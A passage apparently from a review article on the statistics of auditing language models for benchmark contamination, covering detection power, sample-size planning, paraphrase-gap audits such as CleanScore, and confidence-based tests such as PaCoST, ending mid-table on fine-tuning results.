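Lan and colleagues trained their model on every problem in the half of Omni-MATH that they then tested. A real leak may be partial, for example if a web page quotes only some of a benchmark's questions. The exposed fraction, α, is the share of a benchmark's items that the model saw in training.

Shihab and colleagues use two distributions, P₀ for the model's responses to unseen items and P₁ for its responses to seen items. A response is everything the auditor records about one item, which could be a mark, a probability or a set of ten answers. Since the auditor doesn't know which items the model saw, the response to a randomly drawn item follows the mixture

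Q = (1 − α)P₀ + αP₁.

If the benchmark is clean, α is zero and Q is the same as P₀. The audit has to tell the two apart.

Partial exposure makes this harder because it dilutes the average. If seeing an item raises the model's score on it by 30 points, but the model saw only a fifth of the items, the benchmark average rises by 6 points. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) found that its detection test weakened in this way. The test missed only two of the models trained on a random 75% of a dataset, but when the share fell to 50%, it missed some models on every dataset.

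The mixture assumes that training on some items leaves the responses to the others unchanged, which is doubtful for a mathematics benchmark, where practice on half the problems may well help with the rest. The mixture also assumes that the auditor can measure P₀ on unseen items that match the benchmark. If any distribution could count as the clean one, no response would be evidence of contamination.

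### Why more items may not be enough

If the model responds to seen and unseen items in exactly the same way, then P₁, P₀ and Q are all equal, whatever the exposed fraction. Any test will then flag the contaminated benchmark exactly as often as a clean one, however many items the auditor uses. So an auditor can't say that 1,000 items are enough to detect 10% exposure without also saying how differently the model responds to items it has seen.

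Shihab and colleagues measure that difference with a quantity they call behavioral separability, ρ. For each possible response, let r be its probability on a seen item divided by its probability on an unseen one. Then ρ² is the average of (r − 1)² over responses to unseen items. It is zero if responses to seen and unseen items have the same distribution.

For example, say a model answers 20% of unseen items correctly and 50% of seen ones. A correct answer has r = 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a wrong answer has r = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Therefore

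ρ² = 0.2 × 1.5² + 0.8 × 0.375² = 0.5625, and ρ = 0.75.

The limit on what any test can detect follows from the second moment (the average square) of a likelihood ratio:

1. For one item, the probability of the response under the mixture, divided by its probability on a clean benchmark, is L = 1 + α(r − 1).
2. On a clean benchmark, r − 1 averages zero and its square averages ρ², so L² averages 1 + α²ρ².
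3. For m independent items the ratios multiply, so the square of the product averages (1 + α²ρ²)^m.
4. If this number is close to 1, the ratio for the whole sample is nearly always close to 1 too, and the sample contains almost no evidence either way. A standard inequality makes this precise: the power of any test exceeds its false-positive rate by at most ½√((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1).

When α²ρ² is small, (1 + α²ρ²)^m is close to exp((αρ√m)²), so the number of items, the exposed fraction and the separability matter only through the product αρ√m. Halving the exposed fraction has the same effect as testing a quarter as many items.

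In the example with ρ = 0.75, suppose the model saw a fifth of the benchmark and the auditor accepts a 5% false-positive rate. No test can then have more than 30% power with 10 items, or reach 80% power with fewer than 53. These bounds are loose. By the normal approximation, even the best test would need about 275 items for 80% power. Shihab and colleagues prove a similar bound that applies even when the auditor tests every item, if a fixed but unknown subset has leaked.

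The bound does not apply if seen items sometimes produce responses that unseen items never do, because one such response would prove exposure.

### From efficacy to a number of items

An auditor can't calculate ρ without knowing both distributions in full. Most methods reduce each response to a single score anyway and compare averages. For such a score, Shihab and colleagues define

efficacy e = |mean on seen items − mean on unseen items| / standard deviation on unseen items.

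Efficacy can never exceed ρ. The two are equal for right-or-wrong marks, as in the example above, where the efficacy is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

If the model saw a fraction α of the benchmark, the average score shifts by α times the difference between seen and unseen items. Dividing by the standard error gives a shift of αe√m standard errors. As with the paired gap, 80% power at the 5% level requires about 2.486 standard errors (1.645 plus 0.842, before rounding), so

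m ≈ (2.486 / (αe))².

Three cases show how fast this number grows:

| Exposed fraction | Efficacy | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.74 | about 280 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | about 6,900 |
| 0.05 | 0.74 | about 4,500 |

The two efficacies come from an experiment on Pythia-160m, a small open model. Shihab and colleagues continued its training on ordinary text mixed with four copies each of 200 items from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The efficacy was 0.74 when the copies contained the exact questions and answers, and 0.15 when they contained only the answers.

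The second figure did not measure contamination. In a rerun with five random seeds, Shihab and colleagues also trained a matching model on the same background text without any SQuAD items, and it showed the same difference between the two groups of items. After they subtracted this baseline, the difference for answer-only training was −0.01 standard deviations. An auditor who had tested 6,900 items would probably have detected a difference unrelated to exposure.

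The other differences remained after the subtraction: 1.01 standard deviations for exact text, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for questions with their words shuffled. With these values as efficacies at 20% exposure, an audit would need about 150, 320 and 800 items, respectively. Detecting paraphrased contamination would take about twice as many items as detecting exact text. The comparison is rough because only 138 of the 200 questions had a paraphrase that passed the checks, so the paraphrase models were trained on less benchmark text.

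By the same formula, the Zero-CoT Probe needs far more items when the model has seen only part of the benchmark. On the contaminated half of Omni-MATH, accuracy differed by 10 points and about 22% of pairs were discordant. If a clean model had the same share of discordant pairs, the efficacy would be 0.10/√0.22, or about 0.21, and the audit would need about 140 items. If the audited model had seen only a fifth of the problems, the audit would need about 3,400.

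Solving for α instead gives the smallest exposed fraction that an audit of a given size can detect with 80% power, which Shihab and colleagues tabulate:

| Efficacy | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | none | none | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 3.5% |

All these calculations treat the average on unseen items as known exactly. In practice the auditor estimates it from a reference set of n₀ items, so the formula needs an effective number, 1/(1/m + 1/n₀), in place of m. This number is always smaller than n₀. In the first case, which needs about 280 effective items, a reference set of 250 is too small no matter how much of the benchmark the auditor tests. With 1,000 reference items, the auditor needs about 390 benchmark items.

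Privacy researchers plan tests in a similar way. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) calculates a detection limit for tests of whether a model leaks its training records. This limit is the smallest share of leaking records that a test can reliably detect. In one example, the test flags one of 1,000 records that the model never saw, so it must flag seven training records for a significant result. With a false-flag rate of 0.1%, the detection limit for such a comparison is 1.2%, even if the test catches every leaking record.

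### Rare leaks and the limits of averages

An average is a poor statistic when very few items leaked but each stands out. Suppose scores are normally distributed and seen items score two standard deviations higher than unseen ones. The efficacy of the average is then 2, but ρ is about 7.3. Since the number of items needed is inversely proportional to the square of the efficacy, a test of the average needs about 13 times as many items as the best possible test when the leak is small.

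Statisticians have studied this problem for decades. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) analyzes a test that counts how many scores exceed each of a range of thresholds and finds the largest surplus over the number expected by chance. The idea comes from the statistician John Tukey's story about a young psychologist who is proud of 11 significant results from 250 tests, although chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

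*Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extends the theory to general distributions. When the affected fraction of a benchmark with m items is below about 1/√m, most tests based on averages have no power. For 1,000 items, that boundary is around 3%, or 32 leaked items. A test that counts items past a threshold can still work below the boundary if the effect on each leaked item is large and the auditor knows the clean distribution well, including its extremes. Shihab and colleagues tested only averages.

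### Repeated answers to one item

Shihab and colleagues treat all responses to one item, including those to its paraphrases and near-duplicates, as a single outcome. This means an auditor who is short of items can't make up the shortage by asking each question ten times and counting every answer, because repeating a question doesn't change whether the model saw the item. If 5% of a benchmark leaked, a random sample of 20 items has a 36% chance of containing no leaked items, however often the auditor repeats the questions.

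Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the error this causes for ordinary benchmark scores in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Treating the 495 results per model as independent makes the confidence interval for performance on new problems about half as wide as it should be. On average, the models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems, so the extra runs added little information. By the usual correction for grouped data, a typical model's 495 runs gave about as much information as 125 independent ones. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14%.

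Repetition can help more in paired comparisons, where randomness in the answers is typically the larger part of the variance. In a contamination audit, repetition would raise the efficacy, because averaging reduces the spread of scores on unseen items, but it would not change the number of items, m.

### Predicted and observed power

To test whether efficacy predicts power, Shihab and colleagues used models with public training data so that they knew which items each model had seen. They split the items into two halves and measured efficacy on the calibration half. They then drew many mock benchmarks from the other half, each with a known fraction of exposed items, and recorded how often an audit flagged them.

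They tried five scores, all based on the probabilities the model gives to a text's tokens. The simplest is the average loss, which is low when the model gives the tokens high probabilities. Another, Min-K%, averages over only the least probable tokens. They chose the score with the highest efficacy on the calibration half and used it for the audits.

Each audit used a permutation test, which pooled the audited scores with those of 250 unseen reference items, split the pool at random 199 times, and counted how often a random split gave a difference at least as large as the observed one.

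The main power experiment tested two Pythia models and one GPT-Neo model on both news and Wikipedia articles. This gave six combinations of model and text, which the paper calls channels, each with 1,600 seen and 1,600 unseen items. The predicted power curves fitted the observed ones well, with an R² between 0.83 and 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit).

That figure makes the predictions look more accurate than they are, because many of the mock audits were so small or so large that their power was obviously close to zero or one. Where power was between 20% and 90%, the range that matters for choosing a sample size, the average error was 6 to 25 points, depending on the channel.

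All six channels also failed a check on their content. A classifier that read only the texts, without querying the model, could tell seen items from unseen ones with an AUC of about 0.95. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random seen item above a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The two groups came from different collections, so a difference in the model's scores could reflect their subject or style. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the same flaw in earlier research, where seen and unseen texts came from different periods and a classifier could separate them without the model. The six channels therefore support the calculation of power from a difference between two groups, but they do not show that the difference came from training.

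In an earlier experiment on Pythia-1.4b, efficacy estimates from small samples were unstable. With 250 seen and 250 unseen items in each half, the efficacy of average loss was 1.50 in the calibration half and 0.86 in the other. For 20% exposure and 250 reference items, the first value implies that an audit needs 96 benchmark items, and the second about 1,280. With 800 items of each kind per half, the implied effective sample sizes differed by a factor of 1.5 at most.

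### The formula's budgets fall short

Shihab and colleagues then built channels that avoided the content problem. They randomly split 1,400 texts from one collection into halves and continued training a model on four copies of each text in one half. Any systematic difference between the halves had to come from training.

The largest round used six small models trained on Wikipedia and on news articles, which made 12 channels. Nine passed the content check. For each of the nine, the formula predicted how many items would give 80% power at 20% exposure, and 200 new mock audits measured the actual power. It was below 80% in all nine, so the formula's number of items was too small.

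| Model and text | Efficacy | Items by formula | Power | Estimated need | Items by simulation | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, Wikipedia | 2.77 | 22 | 1% | – | none given | – |
| Pythia-70m, news | 2.24 | 36 | 72% | 56 | 56 | 79% |
| Pythia-160m, Wikipedia | 1.67 | 72 | 74% | 84 | 120 | 89% |
| Pythia-410m, news | 2.60 | 26 | 62% | 44 | 52 | 79% |
| GPT-Neo-125m, Wikipedia | 3.15 | 17 | 61% | 30 | 48 | 90% |
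| GPT-Neo-125m, news | 2.85 | 21 | 65% | 38 | 54 | 86% |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 2.39 | 31 | 69% | 52 | 104 | 92% |
| GPT-2, news | 1.88 | 54 | 71% | 68 | 88 | 83% |
| OPT-125m, Wikipedia | 3.47 | 14 | 67% | 26 | 30 | 84% |

In the eight channels where the true requirement could be estimated, audits needed 1.2 to 1.9 times as many items as the formula predicted. For OPT-125m, the formula predicted 14 items, and the audit needed about 26.

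Changes in efficacy between the two halves don't explain the shortfall. In an earlier round, Pythia-410m had an efficacy of 4.62 on the calibration half and 4.31 on the audit half. With the second value, the formula predicts 77% power for the eight items it had prescribed, but the observed power was 56%.

Shihab and colleagues suspect the normal approximation, which is least accurate in samples this small. If about a fifth of the eight items are exposed, the model has seen only one or two, and the average depends heavily on which ones. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found a similar problem with error bars for benchmark accuracy. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%, and they did worse with fewer questions.

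The formula also uses only the spread of scores on unseen items. If seen items score three standard deviations higher and make up a fifth of the sample, the sample's scores are about 1.6 times as spread out as scores on unseen items alone, assuming the same spread within each group. With an efficacy of 0.74, the spread increases by only 4%.

A third possible cause is the permutation test. In the earlier round, it flagged clean benchmarks at most 1.3% of the time in the three channels with usable budgets, instead of the intended 5%, and being that conservative reduces its power. This is probably not the main cause, because the formula also failed in the 12-channel round, where the false-positive rates were between 3% and 6%. Shihab and colleagues did not run the experiments that would separate these causes.

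The formula may work better for weaker signals, which need more items. In the first SQuAD experiment, it predicted 371, 208 and 301 items for three training runs. The audits reached 80% power between 256 and 512 items for the first and third runs, and between 128 and 256 for the second. All three predictions fall within these ranges, but the ranges are wide and the largest samples reused items from a pool of 400. In another channel, the formula prescribed 190 items and the audit had 99% power. The evidence for a shortfall of up to half is therefore strongest for audits of fewer than about 100 items.

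### Planning by simulation

Instead of using the formula, auditors can simulate the audit. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) proposed this approach for language research in general. Researchers generate plausible data many times, run the planned test each time, and count how often it succeeds.

Shihab and colleagues resample actual scores from their calibration items, so they don't have to assume a normal distribution. Their planner has two stages:

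1. It builds mock audits of increasing size from one part of the calibration data and runs the permutation test on them. To allow for uncertainty in the calibration scores, it repeats this on 30 resampled versions of the data. It picks the smallest size at which about nine in ten versions give at least 80% power.
2. It checks that size on a second part of the calibration data. If the result does not clearly exceed 80%, it tries 1.5 times and then twice as many items.

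In the eight channels where the planner produced a sample size, the audits had between 78.5% and 92% power. Six exceeded 80%, and the other two were too close to 80% to tell whether they exceeded it. The planned sample sizes were a median of 1.36 times the estimated number of items needed, and never below that number.

For the Wikipedia channel of Pythia-70m, no sample size up to 192 items passed the first stage, so the planner did not recommend one. The formula had prescribed 22 items, but an audit of that size had 1% power. This is below the 5% expected by chance, which means the score chosen on the calibration items did not work on the audit items.

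A first version of the planner also wrongly gave no number for the earlier channel, where 190 items had 99% power. The planner's guarantee is limited because each part of the calibration data had only 175 seen and 175 unseen items, and because the planner cannot correct for a calibration set that is unlike the benchmark.

### A guaranteed minimum for the exposed fraction

An auditor who finds contamination will usually want to know how much of the benchmark leaked. The natural estimate compares three averages:

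estimated α = (benchmark − unseen) / (seen − unseen).

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a way for auditors who have some items of known status to estimate the share of a benchmark that a model has seen. If unseen items average 0.30, seen items 0.50 and the benchmark 0.34, the estimate is 20%.

Such an estimate can be too high by chance. Shihab and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower bound that exceeds the true fraction at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the scores, as long as they lie between 0 and 1. It adds a safety margin to each of the three averages, always in the direction that lowers the result. For a sample of n items the margin is

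√(ln 120 / 2n),

which is 0.068 for 512 items and 0.098 for 250.

With 512 benchmark items and 250 unseen ones, the bound rises above zero only if the benchmark average exceeds the unseen average by more than 0.166. In the example, the difference is 0.04. In the six channels with 1,600 items of each kind, the difference between seen and unseen items was only 0.11 to 0.26, so 20% exposure would shift the benchmark average by 0.02 to 0.05. The bound was never wrong in the audits of 512 items, but only because it stayed at zero in all of them.

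To certify anything at 20% exposure with a difference of 0.26, the auditor would need about 3,500 benchmark items and as many unseen ones. At 10% exposure with a difference of 0.11, the auditor would need about 79,000 per group. Few benchmarks are that large, so a bound of zero doesn't show that a benchmark is clean, though a bound above zero would be strong evidence of contamination. Opoku and Banahene likewise warn auditors with only tens of items not to be reassured by a wide distribution-free interval of this kind.

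### What the auditor has to know already

All of these calculations start from items the auditor knows the model was trained on and similar items it wasn't. Researchers who train the model themselves have both. An outside auditor of a closed model generally has neither, and Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor then can't determine efficacy and the exposed fraction without further assumptions.

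There are partial substitutes. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* suggests taking seen items from public datasets known to be in the training data, or from texts the model can recite. But the model has probably memorized recited texts better than other seen items, so using them would make the detection method look more effective than it is and the planned audit too small. For image generators, *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) makes synthetic versions of the suspect images and uses them as the unseen group.

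The experiments also differ greatly from a typical audit of a commercial model. The largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, and the channels that passed the content check used models with at most 410 million. Every score tested required log-probability access. Shihab and colleagues specified text-only scores but did not test them. They also did not run their planned test of whether efficacy can predict the failures documented in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026), where only 201 of 335 audit results were correct.

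Without controls, an auditor can still use the table of smallest detectable fractions to work out what a negative result would mean under different assumptions. A negative result from 500 items is fairly good evidence against exposure of 22% or more if the efficacy is at least 0.5. If the efficacy is only 0.1, the same audit would miss 22% exposure nearly nine times in ten and full exposure more than a quarter of the time.

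## Comparing original and reworded questions with 200 items per benchmark

An outside auditor rarely knows whether a given question was in a model's training data, but can always write new questions. CleanScore, the audit method that Opoku and Banahene propose, compares a model's right-or-wrong score on each published question with its scores on two private rewordings. With 200 questions, it can usually detect a ten-point gap. The gap may still be much smaller than the score increase caused by contamination, because a model that has learned a leaked question often does better on the rewordings too.

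### The gap for one question and for a benchmark

CleanScore's rewordings keep the numbers, the facts and the answer, unlike the reference questions in the Zero-CoT Probe. For GSM8K, they change the names, objects and sentence structure. For ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they reword the question but leave the answer options unchanged. A language model drafted the rewordings, and a script checked that they kept the numbers and answers.

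Each item gets a score of 1 or 0 on its original (Y₀) and on its two rewordings (Y₁ and Y₂). Its gap is

D = Y₀ − (Y₁ + Y₂)/2.

A model that gets the original and only one of the two rewordings right has a gap of D = 0.5 on that item. D can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The benchmark's gap is the average of D over all its items, and the auditor estimates it with the average over the n sampled items.

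### Two intervals around the same estimate

Opoku and Banahene always report two 95% intervals. One comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample can stray when every value lies in a known range. For values between −1 and 1, the probability of an error of ε or more is at most 2 exp(−nε²/2). Setting this to 0.05 and solving for ε gives

half-width = √(2 ln(2/0.05) / n).

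This is 0.272 (27.2 points) for 100 items and 0.192 (19.2 points) for 200. It holds for any distribution of gaps, but it is wide because it does not use the observed gaps. An auditor would need about 2,950 items to bring it down to 5 points, and the GSM8K test set has only 1,319.

The other interval uses the normal approximation with the finite-population correction. It is much narrower because it uses the observed spread of the gaps, and most items have a gap of zero. The right-hand column averages over the five models that Opoku and Banahene audited on GSM8K.

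| Items | Distribution-free half-width (points) | Normal-approximation half-width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38.4 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 27.2 | 7.0 |
| 200 | 19.2 | 4.8 |

The narrow interval can fail when few items have a nonzero gap. If 5% of the items in a large benchmark have one, a sample of 50 has about an 8% chance of containing none of them. The estimated gap and spread are then both zero, so the interval has no width. Opoku and Banahene worked through every possible 50-item sample from a sparse population of 1,000 items and found that the interval contained the true gap 91.3% of the time instead of 95%. The figure was 94.7% with 200 items and 95.0% with 500.

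Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals for accuracy scores on a 20-question tool-use benchmark also collapsed to zero width. They also simulated comparisons of two models on the same questions, which resemble CleanScore's comparison of two wordings. In small samples, intervals from both the normal approximation and the bootstrap contained the true difference too rarely, while a Bayesian interval that modeled the pairing did well. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that the normal approximation does worst with small samples and high accuracy.

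For a single accuracy score, the Wilson interval is an easy replacement, and both Bowyer and colleagues and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommend it. But it applies to proportions, so it does not work for D, which has five possible values. Opoku and Banahene instead use the distribution-free interval whenever an audit has fewer than 200 items or fewer than 30 items with a nonzero gap. They call this rule the guardrail and describe its thresholds as practical rather than universal. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately do not name a cutoff, because the sample size at which the normal approximation becomes reliable depends heavily on the context.

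### Why power is zero below 200 items

To measure power, Opoku and Banahene resampled the gaps from their five audits. They simulated an advantage of a chosen size by giving a random share of the zero-gap items a gap of +1, as if the model had learned only the original wording. They counted a detection when the interval required by the guardrail excluded zero.

| Items | GSM8K, 5 points | GSM8K, 10 points | GSM8K, 20 points | ARC, 5 points | ARC, 10 points | ARC, 20 points |
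|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 200 | 56% | 95% | 100% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 400 | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 800 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A two-point advantage on GSM8K took 800 items to detect 82% of the time.

The guardrail causes power to rise from 4% with 100 items to 100% with 200, a larger increase than doubling a sample would normally produce. With 100 items, the estimated gap has to exceed 27.2 points regardless of the data, but with 200 the auditor can switch to the narrower interval.

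A randomization test measures how much evidence the smaller samples contain. For each item, the auditor picks one of the three versions at random to treat as the original, then recomputes the average gap. Repeating this many times shows what gaps would arise if the original had no advantage. The test is close to an exact McNemar test, but with three versions of each question instead of two, so items whose three versions all get the same mark add no noise.

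This test detected a ten-point advantage 77% of the time on GSM8K and 95% on ARC with 100 items, but only 43% and 64% with 50. The guardrail therefore causes most of the loss of power at 100 items. At 50 items, the sample is also too small for reliable detection on GSM8K.

A serious drawback of the test is that it also rejects when the rewordings are slightly harder than the originals. In simulated audits of 200 items with no contamination, it rejected 11% of the time when rewording alone caused a two-point gap, 32% for a five-point gap and 69% for an 8.8-point gap. Opoku and Banahene therefore use it only to support negative results.

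### The control bank

Rewording alone could realistically cause a gap between original and reworded scores. In *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) rephrase benchmark questions and use the change in a model's performance to detect overfitting to the original wording. But *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) finds that rewording changes answers in both directions and can produce patterns that look like contamination. Opoku and Banahene cite a reanalysis by Xiao and Cheng in which paraphrasing alone produced a gap of about 21 points for clean models on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark.

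Opoku and Banahene wrote a control bank of 60 math problems and 40 science questions that had never been public, to separate how much of the gap comes from exposure and how much from rewording. Each has a first version in the style of the benchmark and two rewordings. No model can have seen these questions, so any gap must come from the wording or from chance.

Rewording may not have the same effect on the control bank as on the benchmark. The auditor has to assume that the two effects differ by at most some amount ρ, which Opoku and Banahene call the transport radius and set at 2 points for their main results. The interval for the exposure part then runs

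- from the lower end of the benchmark interval, minus the upper end of the control interval, minus ρ
- to the upper end of the benchmark interval, minus the lower end of the control interval, plus ρ.

The half-width of the combined interval is therefore the sum of the two separate half-widths and ρ. Each separate interval also has to be built at the 97.5% level so that the combined interval has 95% coverage.

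For SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, the half-width on GSM8K is 22.2 points. The 200 audited items contribute 6.6 points, the 60 control items contribute 13.6, and ρ contributes 2. Even if the auditor eliminated the benchmark's sampling error by testing all 1,319 GSM8K questions, the half-width would still be 15.6 points.

Under CleanScore's claim rule, the auditor reports an advantage consistent with exposure only if the intervals for the gap and the exposure part both exclude zero. In simulation, the condition on the exposure part removed nearly all the power to detect a ten-point advantage.

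| Audited items | Control items | GSM8K, 10 points | GSM8K, 20 points | ARC, 10 points | ARC, 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | not used | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 60 (GSM8K) or 40 (ARC) | 5% | 58% | 11% | 64% |
| 200 | 200 | 13% | 91% | 36% | 100% |
| 800 | 200 | 58% | 100% | 87% | 100% |

The rule produces few false positives, flagging at most 0.4% of audits with no planted advantage. But a model with a ten-point advantage on GSM8K would go unflagged 95% of the time.

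Enlarging the control bank to 200 items is not enough by itself, partly because adding two half-widths makes the interval wider than necessary. When the samples are independent, the auditor can add their variances instead, which makes the sampling part of the interval 38% narrower if the standard errors are equal. With 200 items in each sample and the average GSM8K spread in both, this would cut the total half-width from about 13 points to about 9. Opoku and Banahene plan to use this method in a larger audit of 800 benchmark items and 900 control items, which they have registered but not run.

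Ignoring the sampling error in the control bank can mislead an auditor. On ARC, SmolLM2-1.7B has a benchmark gap of 1.5 points and a control gap of −8.8. If the auditor treats the control gap as exact, the interval for the exposure part runs from 5 to 15 points, which looks like contamination. But that control gap comes from 40 questions and has a half-width of 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

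Larger samples also can't make up for a ρ that is too small. In simulations with 800 items in each sample and a true mismatch of 5 points, the interval contained the true value only 44.5% of the time when the auditor assumed no mismatch, and 93% of the time when the auditor assumed 2.5 points. Adding more items would have pushed coverage below 44.5% in the first case, because the interval would have narrowed around the wrong value.

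### Five open models on two benchmarks

Opoku and Banahene audited five open-weight models on 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC. They scored GSM8K from the text the models generated and ARC from the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options. Gaps and half-widths are in percentage points.

| Model | Benchmark | Original v reworded (%) | Gap | Half-width | Items with a nonzero gap | Control gap |
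|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | GSM8K | 72.0 v 70.5 | +1.5 | 4.5 | 58 | +1.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | ARC | 62.5 v 60.8 | +1.8 | 4.0 | 40 | +1.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | GSM8K | 47.5 v 43.0 | +4.5 | 5.8 | 83 | 0.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | ARC | 48.5 v 47.0 | +1.5 | 19.2 | 26 | −8.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | GSM8K | 82.0 v 80.3 | +1.8 | 3.5 | 35 | +0.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | ARC | 59.5 v 59.8 | −0.3 | 19.2 | 27 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 47.5 v 50.0 | −2.5 | 5.5 | 80 | +3.3 |
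| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ARC | 49.5 v 50.3 | −0.8 | 2.9 | 32 | +2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 71.0 v 71.5 | −0.5 | 4.7 | 59 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC | 59.0 v 55.8 | +3.3 | 3.6 | 38 | +2.5 |

Every interval includes zero, so no model meets the claim rule. The gap is unlikely to be much above ten points for eight of the ten pairs, but it could be as large as about 20 points for the two pairs under the guardrail.

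Because of the guardrail, a small difference in the number of items with a nonzero gap can greatly change the half-width. On ARC, Qwen2.5-1.5B has 32 such items and a half-width of 2.9 points. Phi-3-mini has 27 and a half-width of 19.2 points, although the normal approximation would give 2.8.

The same thing happened when Opoku and Banahene raised the limit on answer length in the GSM8K audit. The old limit had cut off many answers, including 29.8% of those from Qwen2.5-7B. With the higher limit, that model's score on the original questions rose from 71% to 93%, and the gap stayed small, at −0.8 points. But only 16 items now had a nonzero gap, so the guardrail applied and the half-width rose from 4.7 points to 19.2. At that rate, an auditor would need about 375 items to find 30 with a nonzero gap. Audits of strong models on easy benchmarks will often have this problem, because a model that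 gets nearly everything right has few nonzero gaps.

Opoku and Banahene later added a distribution-free interval that does use the observed variance. It gives a half-width of 14.4 points for this case, which is better but still three times the original. It doesn't help with 100 items, where one of its two terms alone is 20.7 points.

When ARC was rescored from the letter each model wrote, two models had gaps of +8.8 points on the control bank, and the normal-approximation interval excluded zero for both. Neither model could have seen the control questions, so this is good evidence that rewording alone can cause a sizable gap, although the interval isn't very reliable with control banks this small.

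### PaCoST and the disagreement over Phi-3-mini

An auditor with log-probability access can compare the model's confidence instead of its accuracy. Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, proposed a test of this kind, on the assumption that a model is more confident when it answers questions it was trained on. It works as follows:

1. A language model rewords each question and keeps its meaning and numbers.
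2. The audited model answers both versions.
3. For each version, the auditor shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and records the probability of "Yes" as its confidence.
4. A one-sided paired t-test checks whether confidence is higher on the originals. The statistic is the average difference divided by s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences.

If p is below 0.05, the auditor calls the model contaminated on that benchmark.

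Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on the answers to 1,000 biology questions, then ran the test on samples of three sizes.

| Items | p-value, Llama | p-value, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00000006 | 0.0002 |
| 500 | 0.00001 | 0.00000007 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The p-values were 0.54 or higher on questions left out of training and 0.12 or higher for the models before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the test is stable from 100 to 1,000 items. They did not try fewer than 100 items because they expected too much randomness and considered such small benchmarks rare.

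The verdicts are all correct, but one result per sample size gives little information about stability, as in the Zero-CoT Probe's downsampling experiment. For Mistral, the p-value is far smaller with 500 items than with 1,000. If the 500 were half of the 1,000 and kept the same scores, the other half must have shown no advantage.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the Llama test with five random seeds and got p-values from 0.00000004 to 0.01. An effect that gives a p-value of 0.01 with 1,000 items would typically give about 0.23 with 100, so an auditor with 100 items and an unlucky seed would probably have missed the contamination.

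Zhang and colleagues then tested ten open models on six benchmarks, with 400 items each. Of the 60 p-values, 24 were below 0.05, compared with about three expected by chance. They take this as a sign of widespread suspected contamination. But without a control bank, some of these results could arise because models were more confident on the original wording for other reasons. It is safer to compare two benchmarks, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did in *MMBench-Live*. They found weaker PaCoST signals on a newly generated version of an image-question benchmark than on the original.

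Opoku and Banahene ran a variant of PaCoST on the items from their own audit. They replaced the "Yes" probability with the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer, a measure that Zhang and colleagues had rejected because models tend to be overconfident in their own answers.

The two methods agreed on nine of the ten pairs. On ARC, Phi-3-mini was more confident with the original questions (p = 0.017), but its accuracy was almost the same on both versions. Opoku and Banahene attribute this to the model recognizing the original wording but still picking the same options. That is plausible, since a change in probability often leaves the top choice unchanged, as with Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500. But the result could also be chance, since ten clean tests would produce at least one p-value this small about 16% of the time, and it is not significant after correction for multiple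 testing.

### What a model gains on wording it never saw

To find out how much contamination CleanScore can miss, Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned four small models from different families on the original wording of 100 of the 200 GSM8K items. They kept the rewordings out of training.

Fine-tuning also changes a model's general ability, so they measured each gain against the 100 items they had not leaked. In the first run of Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy rose from 46% to 61% on the leaked wording and fell from 49% to 40% on the original wording of the unleaked items, so the leak added 15 + 9 = 24 points. By the same calculation, it added 17.5 points on rewordings the model had never seen, leaving a difference of only 6.5 points for an auditor to detect.

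They trained each model four times with different random seeds. The averages, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Gain on leaked wording | Gain on unseen rewordings | Visible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
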